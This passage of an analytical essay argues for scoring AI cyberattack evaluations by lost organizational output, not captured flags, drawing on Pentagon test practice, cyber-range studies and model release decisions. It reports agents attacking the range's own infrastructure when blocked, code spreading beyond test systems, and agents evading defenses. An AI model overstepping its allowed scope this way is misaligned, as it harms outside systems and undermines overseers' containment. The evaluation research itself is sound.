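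A mission-based score might not have done better. If Anthropic's evaluators had copied the medical wholesaler's network and measured how many hours of dispatch were lost, Mythos 5 might have left the imitation warehouse running while its code spread to 15 systems elsewhere. The evaluators would then have recorded no mission effect, because the people affected by the spread weren't part of the test.

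### Access that nobody has used yet

Spies and saboteurs often avoid causing disruption, which is a serious problem for a score based on disruption. A well-known example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government says the Chinese state sponsors. In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and several partner agencies reported in the advisory *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transportation and water organizations. It had kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

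The agencies said the choice of targets didn't fit ordinary spying. They judged with high confidence that the group was putting itself in a position to disrupt physical equipment, and were concerned that it would do so in a crisis or war with the United States.

A water company in that position might have supplied its customers without interruption for all five years. On the cyber table top's example scale, the intrusion would rate level 1 for both delay and system performance. The agent that stopped the wholesaler's parcels for three hours would rate level 5 for delay. Ranking the two intrusions by observed delay would therefore put a nuisance above preparations for wartime sabotage. A flag count would do better, because it would at least show that the intruder controlled the machines.

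Spying that takes data is easier to count as a mission effect. DOT&E includes a loss of confidentiality, and the table top's scale has a column for stolen data, so the 2025 campaign could score above zero. But Volt Typhoon's access is valuable mainly for what the group could do with it later, which neither an outage record nor a list of stolen files would show.

### Scoring what an intruder could do

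Defenders of mission-based scoring can reply that testers should rate potential effects as well as observed ones. The Pentagon already does this. A cyber table top covers only potential effects, and the Navy can describe a worse outcome in a deficiency than anyone saw in the test. Under that approach, the water company's intrusion would rate a 5 if experts agreed that the intruder could shut off the supply for a day.

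The reply works, but it turns a measurement into a forecast. The expected loss from dormant access is roughly

*q* × *s* × *h*,

where *q* is the chance that the intruder ever acts, *s* is the chance that the access still works and causes the intended stoppage, and *h* is the length of the stoppage.

Suppose an intruder has the administrator's password to the wholesaler's order server but has not used it, and experts agree that an attack would stop dispatch for 72 hours. Their estimates range from 1% to 30% for *q* over the next year, and from 20% to 80% for *s*. The expected loss is then between 0.14 hours (0.01 × 0.2 × 72) and 17.3 hours (0.3 × 0.8 × 72), a 120-fold range. By contrast, anyone in the warehouse could have timed the three-hour stoppage that the agent caused.

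Most of the uncertainty comes from *q*, which depends on the intruder's intentions, and no test of a network or a model can measure those. Even the US agencies, which had secret intelligence, stated their confidence in Volt Typhoon's purpose but gave no probability that it would attack. Evaluators can avoid guessing *q* by reporting a conditional result, such as "if the intruder acts, dispatch stops for 72 hours". On a range, they could trigger the attack themselves and time the stoppage. The result would be more certain, but it would no longer estimate risk, and evaluators would need to report it separately from any effect the agent caused by itself.

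Scoring potential effects can also make the mission score meaningless. Anyone with administrator access to a server can usually shut down whatever it does, so if testers rate every takeover by its worst imaginable result, nearly all takeovers of important machines will get the top rating. The mission score would then rank intrusions in much the same order as a count of the machines the intruder controls.

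The Navy's rule that a deficiency needs a complete chain of weaknesses guards against claiming effects that were never demonstrated. According to OpenAI, the agents modified one private code repository at Hugging Face, but nothing they wrote there went into production. A tester who wanted to claim that the agents could have planted harmful code in models that other companies download would have to demonstrate the missing steps or disclose them as assumptions, like white cards.

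## What mission-based scoring would require of ranges and evaluators

To demonstrate those missing steps, evaluators would need a range that includes an organization carrying out its normal work. Navy testers prefer to test on a working ship, but AI evaluators can't expect a company to let them run an unpredictable agent in its warehouse. They would have to reproduce the warehouse's operations on the range.

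### Giving the intruder something to interrupt

Evaluators would first have to define the mission as something they can count, such as "ship every order on the day it arrives" rather than the vaguer "keep the business running." They would then need to establish a baseline by running the range for several ordinary days without an attacker and recording how many orders it ships each day and how much that number varies.

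Evaluators who ignore the baseline can credit or blame the wrong party. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a 30-machine network with 30 flags. It captured 20 flags with no defender and 20 with a defending agent guarding one database server. The paper still credits the defender with 33% success because ten flags were left. Evaluators would make the same mistake if they blamed an intruder for every order a warehouse failed to ship, including those it would have missed without the intrusion.

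The range also needs incoming orders and someone or something to process them. A script can cheaply enter an order every 36 seconds and behaves the same way in every run, but it won't phone the IT desk when the screen freezes or start packing from printed lists. Real staff would do both, but they cost far more. Language models could play the staff if evaluators had evidence that the models respond to a frozen screen much as packers do.

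The range must also reproduce how tasks depend on systems. Packing may need the order database, labels may need a link to the carrier, and both may need a login server that nobody had identified as important. If the builders save time by storing the packers' passwords on their terminals, the simulated warehouse will keep running after an agent knocks out the login server, even though the real one would stop.

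All this takes skilled labor. Experts have traditionally scripted a range's networks, services and attacks by hand. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes newer work in which AI agents write and check the configurations. That should reduce the labor, but an agent working from documents will miss a dependency that nobody wrote down.

### Defenders and recovery

Active defenders can change the result completely. The table shows how many flags Opus 4.6 captured in one-hour tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, with the same model defending.

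| Defense | 6-machine network | 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one web server | 4 of 6 | 18 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The agent that controlled every machine cost less than $3 in computing per test, so adding a defender need not be expensive. Its perfect score on the larger network is a good reason to measure effects on the mission. It stopped the attacker with firewall rules that made every server unreachable. If those rules also shut out customers and staff, the defender did more damage than most intruders would. The researchers counted flags and didn't measure service to ordinary users, so their results don't show whether the rules shut those users out.

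Evaluators also have reason to record alarms, because a security team might act on them before the agent reaches anything important. Liu and colleagues found that agents could alter their attack code to get past a machine's defenses, but left warning signals when under pressure.

The range needs working backups and someone to restore systems from them. Without a recovery procedure, every stoppage lasts until the test ends, and an attack that staff could undo in ten minutes looks as bad as one that would take them a week. The test must also be long enough, because evaluators can't observe a five-hour stoppage in a one-hour session.

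### Measuring lost output

Consider an invented distributor, larger than the medical wholesaler, that ships 100 orders an hour around the clock. After an intrusion, it ships only 40 an hour for five hours and then recovers. If *B* is the normal number of orders in an hour and *Y* is the number actually shipped, the loss is the difference added up over every hour *t* of the period:

lost output = Σ (*B*ₜ − *Y*ₜ) = 5 × (100 − 40) = 300 orders.

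The proportional loss is the lost output divided by normal output for the period. The distributor normally ships 2,400 orders in 24 hours, so a loss of 300 orders is 12.5% of a day's output.

A complete three-hour stoppage and a longer partial slowdown can both lose 300 orders, but they may matter very differently to a customer who needs one urgent delivery. Evaluators should therefore report the lowest hourly order rate and the length of the disruption along with the total orders lost.

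The total also depends on when evaluators stop counting. If orders keep arriving at 100 an hour and the recovered warehouse can ship 120, it will clear the backlog of 300 in 15 hours. Twenty hours after the trouble began, the net loss is zero, but about 2,000 orders have shipped late, by an hour and a half on average and by as much as three hours. Those delays would matter to a distributor that supplies hospitals, even if one that sells garden furniture might care only about the final count.

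The instruments that measure the mission have to be outside the agent's reach. If the order database is the only record of what the warehouse shipped, an agent that corrupts it also corrupts the score. An independent counter at the simulated loading dock would avoid this, but its clock has to match the one used for the attack logs. Otherwise, evaluators can't tell whether output fell before or after the intrusion began.

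Even good instruments can't detect every loss. If ordinary daily output has a standard deviation of 60 orders, a loss of 300 is easy to see in a single day, but a loss of 50 could be chance. The difference in mean daily output between *n* attacked days and *n* ordinary days has a standard error of 60 × √(2/*n*), assuming that attacks don't change the variation. Evaluators would need about 12 days of each for a loss of 50 to be twice the standard error.

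### Resetting and repeating the test

Those days are comparable only if each begins from the same state. Evaluators have to restore the machines, data, passwords, firewall rules, unfinished orders and logs. In another test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, on an imitation corporate network, a defender changed the administrators' passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and found one of the new passwords in a record of the defender's commands. An uncleared log could give the next agent similar help. Evaluators may also need new staff, since they can't reset people's memories.

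The cost of each run determines how many runs evaluators can afford. With a budget *b*, a cost per run *c* and a standard deviation *s* between runs, the standard error of the average loss is *s* × √(*c*/*b*). For example, if evaluators have $100,000 left after building the range and the standard deviation is 200 orders, the standard error is 200 × √(*c*/100,000) orders, with *c* in dollars.

| Kind of run | Cost per run | Runs affordable | Standard error |
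|---|---|---|---|
| Paid staff and defenders | $10,000 | 10 | 63 orders |
| Scripts and AI defenders | $200 | 500 | 9 orders |

These prices are invented, but a real evaluator would face the same choice. The scripted runs give a more precise answer, but the warehouse they simulate is less realistic. Precision also takes time, since 500 one-day runs on a single copy of the range would take more than 16 months. A sensible compromise is to use scripts for most runs and staff for a few, then check whether the losses are similar in both.

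Realistic tests so far have had very few runs. On their corporate network, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that a defender using Opus 4.6 reduced the number of machines the attacker took over by 45%, from 11 to 6. But an earlier undefended attempt had also ended with 6, after some workstations crashed. The attack also took 12 hours with the defender, compared with about 4 in the undefended attempt that reached 11 machines. This is some evidence that the defender helped, but it comes from one defended run.

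Results from a second network, with two organizations, show that evaluators should also use the same time limit with and without defenders. The attacker gained control of 16 machines without defenders and none with them. But it needed several undefended sessions to reach 16, the longest lasting over 22 hours, while the defended run ended after about 7 hours. One undefended session of just over 4 hours had yielded only 3 machines, so the defenders' real effect may be much smaller than the drop from 16 to none suggests.

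### Range validation

A precise result can still be wrong about the real organization. OPTEVFOR warns of three risks when testers replace a ship with a laboratory or range:

- They may find a weakness that exists only on the range, and then waste effort investigating it.
- They may miss a weakness that exists only on the ship.
- They may have to check the range's findings again on the ship, which lengthens the second test and makes it more expensive.

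The third risk is also an advantage, because the Navy can usually run a check on a ship. AI evaluators rarely have a real organization on which to run a second test, so they are unlikely to discover the first two kinds of error.

The Navy's remedy is a table of differences. The office developing the system lists every hardware, software and interface component, and says how the range's version differs from the one in use. It also has to list missing components and simulated devices, and explain how each affects the system's behavior. For the distributor, part of such a table might look like this:

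| Component | Real distributor | Range | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Current version | Same version and settings | None known |
| Backup | Takes five hours to restore | Holds 1% of the data and takes three minutes | Greatly understates lost output |
| Carrier's booking system | Sometimes rejects bookings | Simulation that accepts everything | Can miss delays caused by false bookings |
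| Night monitoring | An outside company watches for alarms | None | Makes attacks succeed too often |
| Packing staff | 30 people on two shifts | Scripts | Misses workarounds and phone calls to the IT desk |

The importance of a difference depends on the claim, so adding up the rows would not give a useful realism score. Even with the small backup, evaluators can show that an agent can reach the order database from a clerk's account, but they can't support any claim about how long dispatch would stop.

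OPTEVFOR then decides whether to accredit the range fully, with limitations or not at all. If the range is nearly identical to the real system and testers will follow up on that system, the limitation may be only minor. If the differences are large and no follow-up is scheduled, the limitation is at least major. By that standard, most mission results from AI ranges would carry a major limitation.

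People are the hardest component to validate because, as OPTEVFOR warns, authentic responses are very difficult to obtain on a range. Staff hired for a test know that something is about to go wrong, and they won't face angry customers if an order is late. They may notice the attack sooner than real packers would, which would make the estimated loss too low, or skip a tedious workaround that real packers would use, which would make it too high. Evaluators can't assume that these errors cancel out.

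Validation is even harder when the organization is invented. Its designers know every machine, but they have no real distributor to put in the second column of the table. They could compare the invented one with several real distributors, asking how long each takes to restore a database and how often its staff report a frozen screen. The range would then represent a plausible distributor, which may be enough to compare models but not to predict a particular company's loss.

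### Months of preparation

OPTEVFOR starts planning at least nine months before a test, and more than 12 for some ships and global systems. Gathering documents takes the most time. Planners need network diagrams, addresses, software versions, firewall rules, descriptions of every interface and the results of earlier tests. Some of these are out of date or don't exist, and vendors may treat others as trade secrets. OPTEVFOR also visits the site and must have the money in place 45 days before the test starts. After the test, a scoring board has 30 days, or 45 for a large platform such as a ship, to check that the testers collected the data they needed.

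Nine months would be far too long for a release like Kimi K3's, but evaluators can do most of the planning before a model exists, as they can with impact ratings. They would still have to keep the range up to date. The Department of War wants testers of its cyber weapons to consider changes in the target environment when deciding whether to retest. If AI evaluators update the range, they can't compare new models' results with those of older models unless they keep the old range running or can retest the older models.

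Sharing ranges would spread their cost. The Department of War gives its own organizations free use of the National Cyber Range Complex, a set of closed, reusable ranges, so each doesn't have to build its own. AI evaluators could similarly pool their money for a shared range. But the more people use a range, the more likely its details are to end up in a model's training data.

### Keeping the agent inside

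Only the authority that put a component on the Navy's off-limits list can remove it. Planners also write a "no effect/no strike" list of components that attackers may pass through to reach a target but don't attack for their own sake or collect data from. The program office must give a reason and an exact identifier, such as an address, for every entry on either list.

On the distributor's range, the off-limits list would include the scoring equipment, the machines that host the range and any connection to the outside world. An old mail server could go on the second list if it is a realistic route to the warehouse but is not used for shipping.

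Stronger defenses may make these lists more important. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that some agents, when defenders blocked them, attacked the range's own infrastructure and the defender's machine. The researchers then added explicit limits to the agents' instructions. Instructions alone are too weak, so someone should also check that the network blocks forbidden connections. Anthropic traced three of its incidents to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner about whether the test machines had internet access. Trying to open an outside website from the agent's machine would probably have revealed the mistake.

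The Department of War also requires a formal hazard assessment before testers finalize the test plan for a cyber weapon. The assessment identifies possible contact with critical infrastructure and other high-consequence systems, and testers use it to set strict boundaries. AI evaluators who give agents any route to the internet have as much reason to do a hazard assessment.

### A water plant and other physical targets

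A simulated water plant already has several of the parts that mission-based scoring would need. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes work with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab. In summer 2025, the lab's researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce cyberattacks on a detailed model of a water treatment plant. They built tools that let Claude turn written instructions into long chains of attack steps. They estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of multiple weeks.

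Water treatment has an obvious measure of mission success, such as liters of safe water per hour. But the published result is the time the researchers saved, with no figure for lost or contaminated water. This was reasonable to report, since PNNL's purpose was to help defenders test their systems. The result is evidence that AI can greatly reduce the time needed to prepare realistic tests, but it provides very little evidence of how much harm Claude could do to a water supply.

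The method could also make attacks easier to repeat, because testers can run the same attack again after changing a defense. AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* reports that PNNL hopes to make the system, called ALOHA, open-source. However, when a supplied tool for getting past a Windows security feature failed, Claude switched to a different known technique. A human attacker might do the same, but if the agent changes its method between runs, evaluators can't be sure that the new defense caused any difference in results. They would have to compare the logs or average over many runs.

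Two benchmarks from 2026 give agents physical processes to attack. One of them, *PLCBench*, tests whether agents can turn access to a programmable logic controller, a small computer that operates equipment such as pumps and valves, into a lasting physical effect. Changing a value in the controller isn't enough, because the value may have nothing to do with the process, the control program may overwrite it, or the change may be too small or too brief to matter. A benchmark that counted every accepted command as a success would overstate the danger in all three cases.

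*CritBench* (2026) tests five models on 81 tasks involving digital electrical substations. It places the tasks that involve manipulating the physical process in the harder tiers and reports each model's average accuracy over three runs. That accuracy measures task completion, even if some tasks end in a physical effect. To get a mission score, evaluators would have to connect the substation to simulated customers and record how many lost power and for how long.

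A more realistic attack doesn't by itself produce a mission score either. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* announces a suite of scenarios based on real attacks. No model had solved any of the scenarios at the time. The announcement describes the attacker's side in some detail but gives no measure of the target organization's work.

### Who has to judge

Mission-based scoring requires more than one kind of expert to decide what a fall in output means and whether the agent caused it.

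The people who do the work should judge the mission effect, as a system's users do in the Department of War's table tops. A warehouse manager, for example, knows whether 40 orders an hour is a bad afternoon or a crisis, and whether packers would switch to printed lists. Cyber testers have to determine whether output fell because the agent overwrote a database, a defender blocked the wrong address, or the range itself broke down.

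An analyst should set the criteria before the first run, including the measure of output, the period to count, how to treat orders that ship late, and which runs to exclude. The rule for excluding runs can decide the result. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times on a 15-machine network, eight runs captured at most one of the 27 flags because connections dropped or tools froze. Counting those runs as failures makes the model look almost harmless, but excluding them leaves only two runs. Either choice is defensible if made in advance, but an analyst who has already seen the scores can pick the one that gives the result they prefer.

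None of the three should have a stake in the result. A developer preparing to release a model would like the loss to be small, and a company that sells defenses would like it to be large. In the Navy, the office developing the system supplies the table of differences, but OPTEVFOR decides whether to accept the range. AI evaluators could likewise have one organization build the range and another validate it.

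### The victim's share of the result

The main theoretical objection to mission scores is that they depend on the victim as much as on the model. The loss depends partly on backups, as it did at the wholesaler. If the distributor had recovered in one hour instead of five, it would have lost 60 orders instead of 300. An official would therefore be mistaken to read "12.5% of a day's output" as a property of the model.

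Task scores, like mission scores, depend partly on the victim. Opus 4.6 captured six flags or none on the same six-machine network, depending on who defended it. Designers of flag tests control for this by giving every model the same target, and mission evaluators can do the same. But mission scores depend on more of the victim's qualities, and some of these, such as backups and spare stock, may matter only after the agent has finished.

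The Department of War's list of considerations for testing cyber weapons has separate entries for the weapon's effectiveness and the damage to the target. Evaluators of AI agents could likewise report separately what the agent did to the systems and what the organization lost.

The usual reply to the objection is to test several organizations, hold each one's defenses fixed, compare models, and report the spread. Write the average loss that model *m* causes at organization *v* as

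*L*(*m*, *v*) = *a*(*m*) + *b*(*v*) + *c*(*m*, *v*).

Here *a* is the model's general effect, *b* is the organization's general fragility, and *c* is the effect specific to that model and organization together. Subtracting one model's loss from another's at the same organization removes *b* but not *c*, because one model may be especially good at attacking the software that organization uses. The table shows invented average losses, as shares of a day's output.

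| Organization | Model A | Model B | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor with nightly backups | 5% | 12.5% | +7.5 |
| Distributor with hourly backups | 2% | 3% | +1 |
| Clinic's appointment desk | 1% | 10% | +9 |
| Water plant with manual controls | 3% | 0.5% | −2.5 |
| Average | 2.75% | 6.5% | +3.75 |

Model B does more damage at three of the four organizations, and more than twice as much on average. The comparison removes much of the victim's influence, so the reply partly succeeds. But if these four were a random sample of organizations, the 95% interval for the average difference would run from about −5 to +12 percentage points, so the results wouldn't establish that model B is more harmful in general. Running each test a thousand times wouldn't change this, because more runs only make each row more accurate. Evaluators would need to test more organizations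 to find out whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

Acting on that conclusion would be expensive. $100,000 would pay for ten staffed runs, barely one for each of the eight combinations in the table, and that excludes the cost of building four ranges. Some of the building has already been done, since PNNL's *Water Treatment System Platform* page also lists platforms for a hydroelectric dam and a seaport. But evaluators will tend to choose organizations with good documents and helpful engineers. Those organizations may also have better backups, so their average loss could understate the loss at other organizations.

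Evaluators should also choose targets on which models can score differently. Every model scores zero if a plant's operators can always switch to manual control in time, and every model that reaches a company's database does the same damage if the company has no backups. Evaluators would learn no more about the models from four such organizations than from one.

Evaluators need one series of results with the original defenders, to compare models, and another with current defenders, to estimate what an attack would do now. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay challenging because defenders will improve along with attackers. That would help with saturation, but if evaluators upgrade the defender whenever they test a new attacker, the loss could stay at 12.5% for years while the danger grows for every company that hasn't upgraded. If they never upgrade the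 defender, the test will eventually measure attacks on defenses that companies no longer use.

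## Which decisions the two kinds of finding have informed

A mission-based test can take months to prepare, so it matters whether anyone acts on the result. The Pentagon has had results from these tests for years and has used them mostly to judge its own systems. AI developers have relied on task scores, counts of software flaws and their own judgment for their decisions.

### Test results that officials discounted

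The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. For its 2018 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, auditors read cyber test reports from 2012 to 2017 on weapons under development and interviewed officials from nine programs. Testers had routinely found weaknesses that threatened missions. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

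Those are task results, and one Pentagon test official warned GAO against giving them much weight. A determined attacker may spend months or years on a system, so it hardly matters whether a password takes hours or days to crack. The same objection applies to ranking AI models by how fast they capture a flag, if the attackers of concern can wait.

A few of the tests also produced mission effects. One team rebooted a system, which briefly kept it from carrying out its mission. The operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. In another test, the operators needed outside help to restore their system. These findings call for different remedies from the nine-second password, because a longer password wouldn't help operators tell an attack from an ordinary crash.

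Programs were slow to fix the weaknesses they knew about. One had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the same flaws to take control. Its officials said they had a solution but hadn't put it in place, and blamed a contractor's error. Another test team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

Some officials also objected that testers had more information and access than a real enemy would. Test organizations and the National Security Agency (NSA) dismissed this objection because real enemies don't face a test's limits on time and money. One team, for example, had only 41 hours with its system.

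Like a white card, the extra help makes an attack look more likely than it is, but an official who thinks such access is unlikely still needs to know whether the crew could cope. The objection is also weak for the many tests in which the teams needed only basic tools and default passwords that anyone could look up.

GAO doesn't say whether officials discounted mission effects more or less readily than stolen passwords, and the nine programs it covered weren't a representative sample. The report is good evidence that officials can ignore a serious finding, but it doesn't show which kind persuades them more.

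### Fielding and funding

The clearest effect was on policy. GAO counted at least 15 new or revised Pentagon policies and guides on weapon cybersecurity after 2014. A 2015 change required weapons to keep working in a degraded cyber environment. But in a March 2021 follow-up, GAO found that three of the five weapon contracts it reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements when the government awarded them.

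The closest example of a mission-minded assessment informing a fielding decision comes from the Air Force. The service was about to expand a new system for providing IT from a few bases to the whole department when the 16th Air Force, which handles cyber operations, asked DOT&E about the risks. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the assessment informed the commander's approval of the expansion. DOT&E doesn't disclose the risks, any conditions on the approval, or whether the commander would have approved the expansion without the assessment, so the case doesn't show that the assessment changed the decision.

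Findings have also changed systems before the military fielded them. DOT&E gave six cyber assessments to the Joint Fires Network, a program that helps commanders coordinate attacks, and reports that the assessments led to early repairs. Such repairs may be the most common benefit of these tests.

Other systems have gone into use with little mission evidence. The Navy fielded new versions of its Triton surveillance drone in fiscal 2025 without operational testing of how well they work, though DOT&E sent it a classified report that included an initial cyber assessment. DOT&E also still lacked the data to judge whether US Cyber Command's own network of tools could carry out its mission under cyberattack, and repeated recommendations from the two previous years.

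The influence on spending is harder to trace. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that fairly simple cyberattacks using radio signals caused critical mission disruptions, and it urged the Pentagon to consider such attacks when allocating resources. Two years later, DOT&E's cyber program was running events on aircraft transponders and on attacks that combine radio and computer networks. The finding may well have influenced what testers examined next, but none of these public accounts links a change in a weapon's budget to a measured mission effect.

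The annual totals do not show that systems are improving either. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems (50%) survivable, compared with 40 of 132 (30%) over the previous nine years. Most of the failures involved cyber vulnerabilities. But with only 12 systems, the 95% interval for the 2025 rate runs from 25% to 75%, and DOT&E evaluates different systems each year.

The measured effects may also be too mild. In an older report, DOT&E complained that exercise leaders seldom let troops experience realistic cyber effects. By fiscal 2025, it was running 16 assessments of mission effects during exercises. Commanders allowed controlled, low-impact attacks but remained cautious about attacks that might disrupt training.

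### A smaller test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions the law doesn't require and to cut its civilian staff. The office went from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth expected the changes to save $300 million a year and speed up the delivery of weapons.

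The number of programs under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cut was one reason, and Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) also lists completed tests, canceled programs and mergers. But the staff shrank much faster than the number of programs, so DOT&E went from about two programs for each authorized civilian position to nearly six, not counting military staff or contractors.

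In *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026), GAO concluded that the cuts limit how deeply and widely DOT&E can oversee weapons. The work stoppage on one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. DOT&E's staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in areas where they lacked expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The staff have an interest in a larger office, but they are also best placed to see what goes unexamined.

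The cuts may also make the remaining findings easier to ignore. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes GAO as saying that senior civilians had put DOT&E "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs. GAO said losing them had affected how relevant the military departments consider DOT&E to their decisions. AI evaluators could face the same problem. If a developer's test team reports to the manager who wants to release the model, a measured three-hour stoppage may have no more influence than a count of captured flags.

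### Thresholds for harm, tests of skill

AI developers have written risk thresholds into their safety frameworks to try to decide in advance which findings should matter. The frameworks they published in 2025 differ in how they treat cyberattacks.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is meant to prevent "severe harm", such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but its cyber thresholds are based on a model's skills. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

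Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 includes harm in its cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy named cyber operations as a capability to investigate but required no safeguards for it.

| Framework | What the threshold is about | A published test result | Missing link |
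|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Skill against well-defended targets | GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges | From skill to severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | Added expected harm | Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set and none of 13 in the next | From solved challenges to the number, success and cost of attacks |
| Anthropic | No set threshold in 2025 | Mythos Preview found unknown flaws in widely used software | From flaws to a level of risk |

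OpenAI's tests fit its thresholds fairly well, because both concern what a model can do. But the thresholds rest on OpenAI's assumption that a model with those skills could cause severe harm, which is plausible but not tested by any challenge score.

Google's threshold uses the better criterion, since a decision about release should depend on harm. But Google can't determine harm from its tests without the other terms of the risk equation, such as the number of attackers.

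A low score is more useful here than a high one. If a model fails at tasks much easier than a real attack, even with a large token budget, it is unlikely to add much harm by carrying out attacks itself. Google uses its scores partly in this way, with an internal alert level that a model reaches before the threshold. But once a model solves 11 of 12 hard challenges, the test no longer provides evidence that the added harm would be small, and it doesn't measure how much harm to expect.

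### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't offer it to the public. It gave access to selected technology, security and financial companies through its Project Glasswing program so they could find and fix flaws in important software. About 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

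Anthropic published its technical evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which presented Project Glasswing as a response to the model's skill at computer security. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In May, Cheng and colleagues wrote that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits and combine the exploits into complete attacks.

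*Section 3*, an outside summary of the cyber part of the system card in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model, reports that the model had saturated nearly all existing benchmarks. Looking for flaws in real software was a better test because nobody had planted the flaws and millions of people used the programs. But it still measured the model's skill rather than what would stop working if attackers used the flaws.

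AISI published its evaluation after the announcement, so its range results weren't part of Anthropic's public case on April 7. They later supported the decision, since the model finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, but they were also consistent with a less alarming view because that network had no defenders.

A mission-based test would probably not have changed the initial decision. If the model had attacked a simulated distributor without stopping dispatch, that would have been little evidence about the thousands of other organizations that used the flawed software, and releasing the model widely would still have been risky. If dispatch had stopped for a week, Anthropic would have had one more reason for a choice it was already making. Incomplete evidence could also be enough to justify limiting access at first, because Anthropic could widen access later but couldn't undo any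 attacks that followed a general release.

Mission findings would have been more useful for the next decision, which was what flaws to fix first. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The restriction therefore gave partners limited time to fix flaws. In an invented example, partners who had 3,000 flaws and fixed 200 a month would still have 1,800 left after six months and 600 after a year. With any such backlog, defenders have to set priorities, and they could base these on the mission effect of each attack but not on a count of flaws.

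Companies don't always make the same decision based on the same evidence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite rating it "Critical" for cyber capability. A company can judge that its safeguards reduce the risk enough, but a capability rating alone can't show whether that judgment is right.

### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the model less skilled at hacking, instead of restricting who could use it. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

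A task score suits one part of this decision very well, because Moonshot wanted to know whether removing the material reduced the model's hacking skill and had results on the same test to compare. The removal did reduce it, but only by a small amount compared with the overall improvement. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

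The 9.5-point difference could have a trivial or a large effect on real attacks. If each score is the chance of completing one step of an attack, an attacker who needs only one step and can retry freely would need an average of 1.23 attempts instead of 1.10, or 12% more. But if an attack takes ten such steps in a row with no retries, the chance of completing it falls from 37% (0.905^10) to 12% (0.81^10). A company with alert defenders is closer to the second case, because a failed step may end the attack. The same difference may therefore protect a well-defended company much more than the medical wholesaler.

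Moonshot also made the model's weights public on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone with enough computing power and suitable data can therefore train the model further, and Moonshot cannot stop them. Before relying on this safeguard, a decision maker would want to know how much it costs to restore the score to 90.5%. If a criminal group could do it for $500, the removal would deter only people with no technical skill, whereas a cost of $5 million would make it a much stronger safeguard.

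Removing the knowledge also hinders defenders, since security teams use much of it to test their own networks. A mission-based comparison could measure both effects. Evaluators would attack the same organizations with the original and altered versions of the model, then have defenders use each version to protect them. If the altered version led to shorter stoppages in the first test but longer ones in the second, the removal might not be worthwhile.

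### The NSA's classified benchmark

The US government has begun to set its own threshold. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave several agencies until August 1 to develop a classified process to "assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

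The threshold's wording concerns capability and doesn't mention lost services, economic damage or injuries. The NSA could choose to measure these, and it knows a great deal about real targets. But because the process is classified, outsiders can't tell whether a model qualifies because it solved a set of challenges or because it stopped a simulated power company from supplying electricity.

The designation doesn't ban a model. Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come before publication, although Breaking Defense (2026) described this as access for 30 days before publication. This section of the order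 also can't be used to create a mandatory license for new models.

Thirty days is enough for many automated tests, but the NSA would have to prepare any mission-based ranges in advance.

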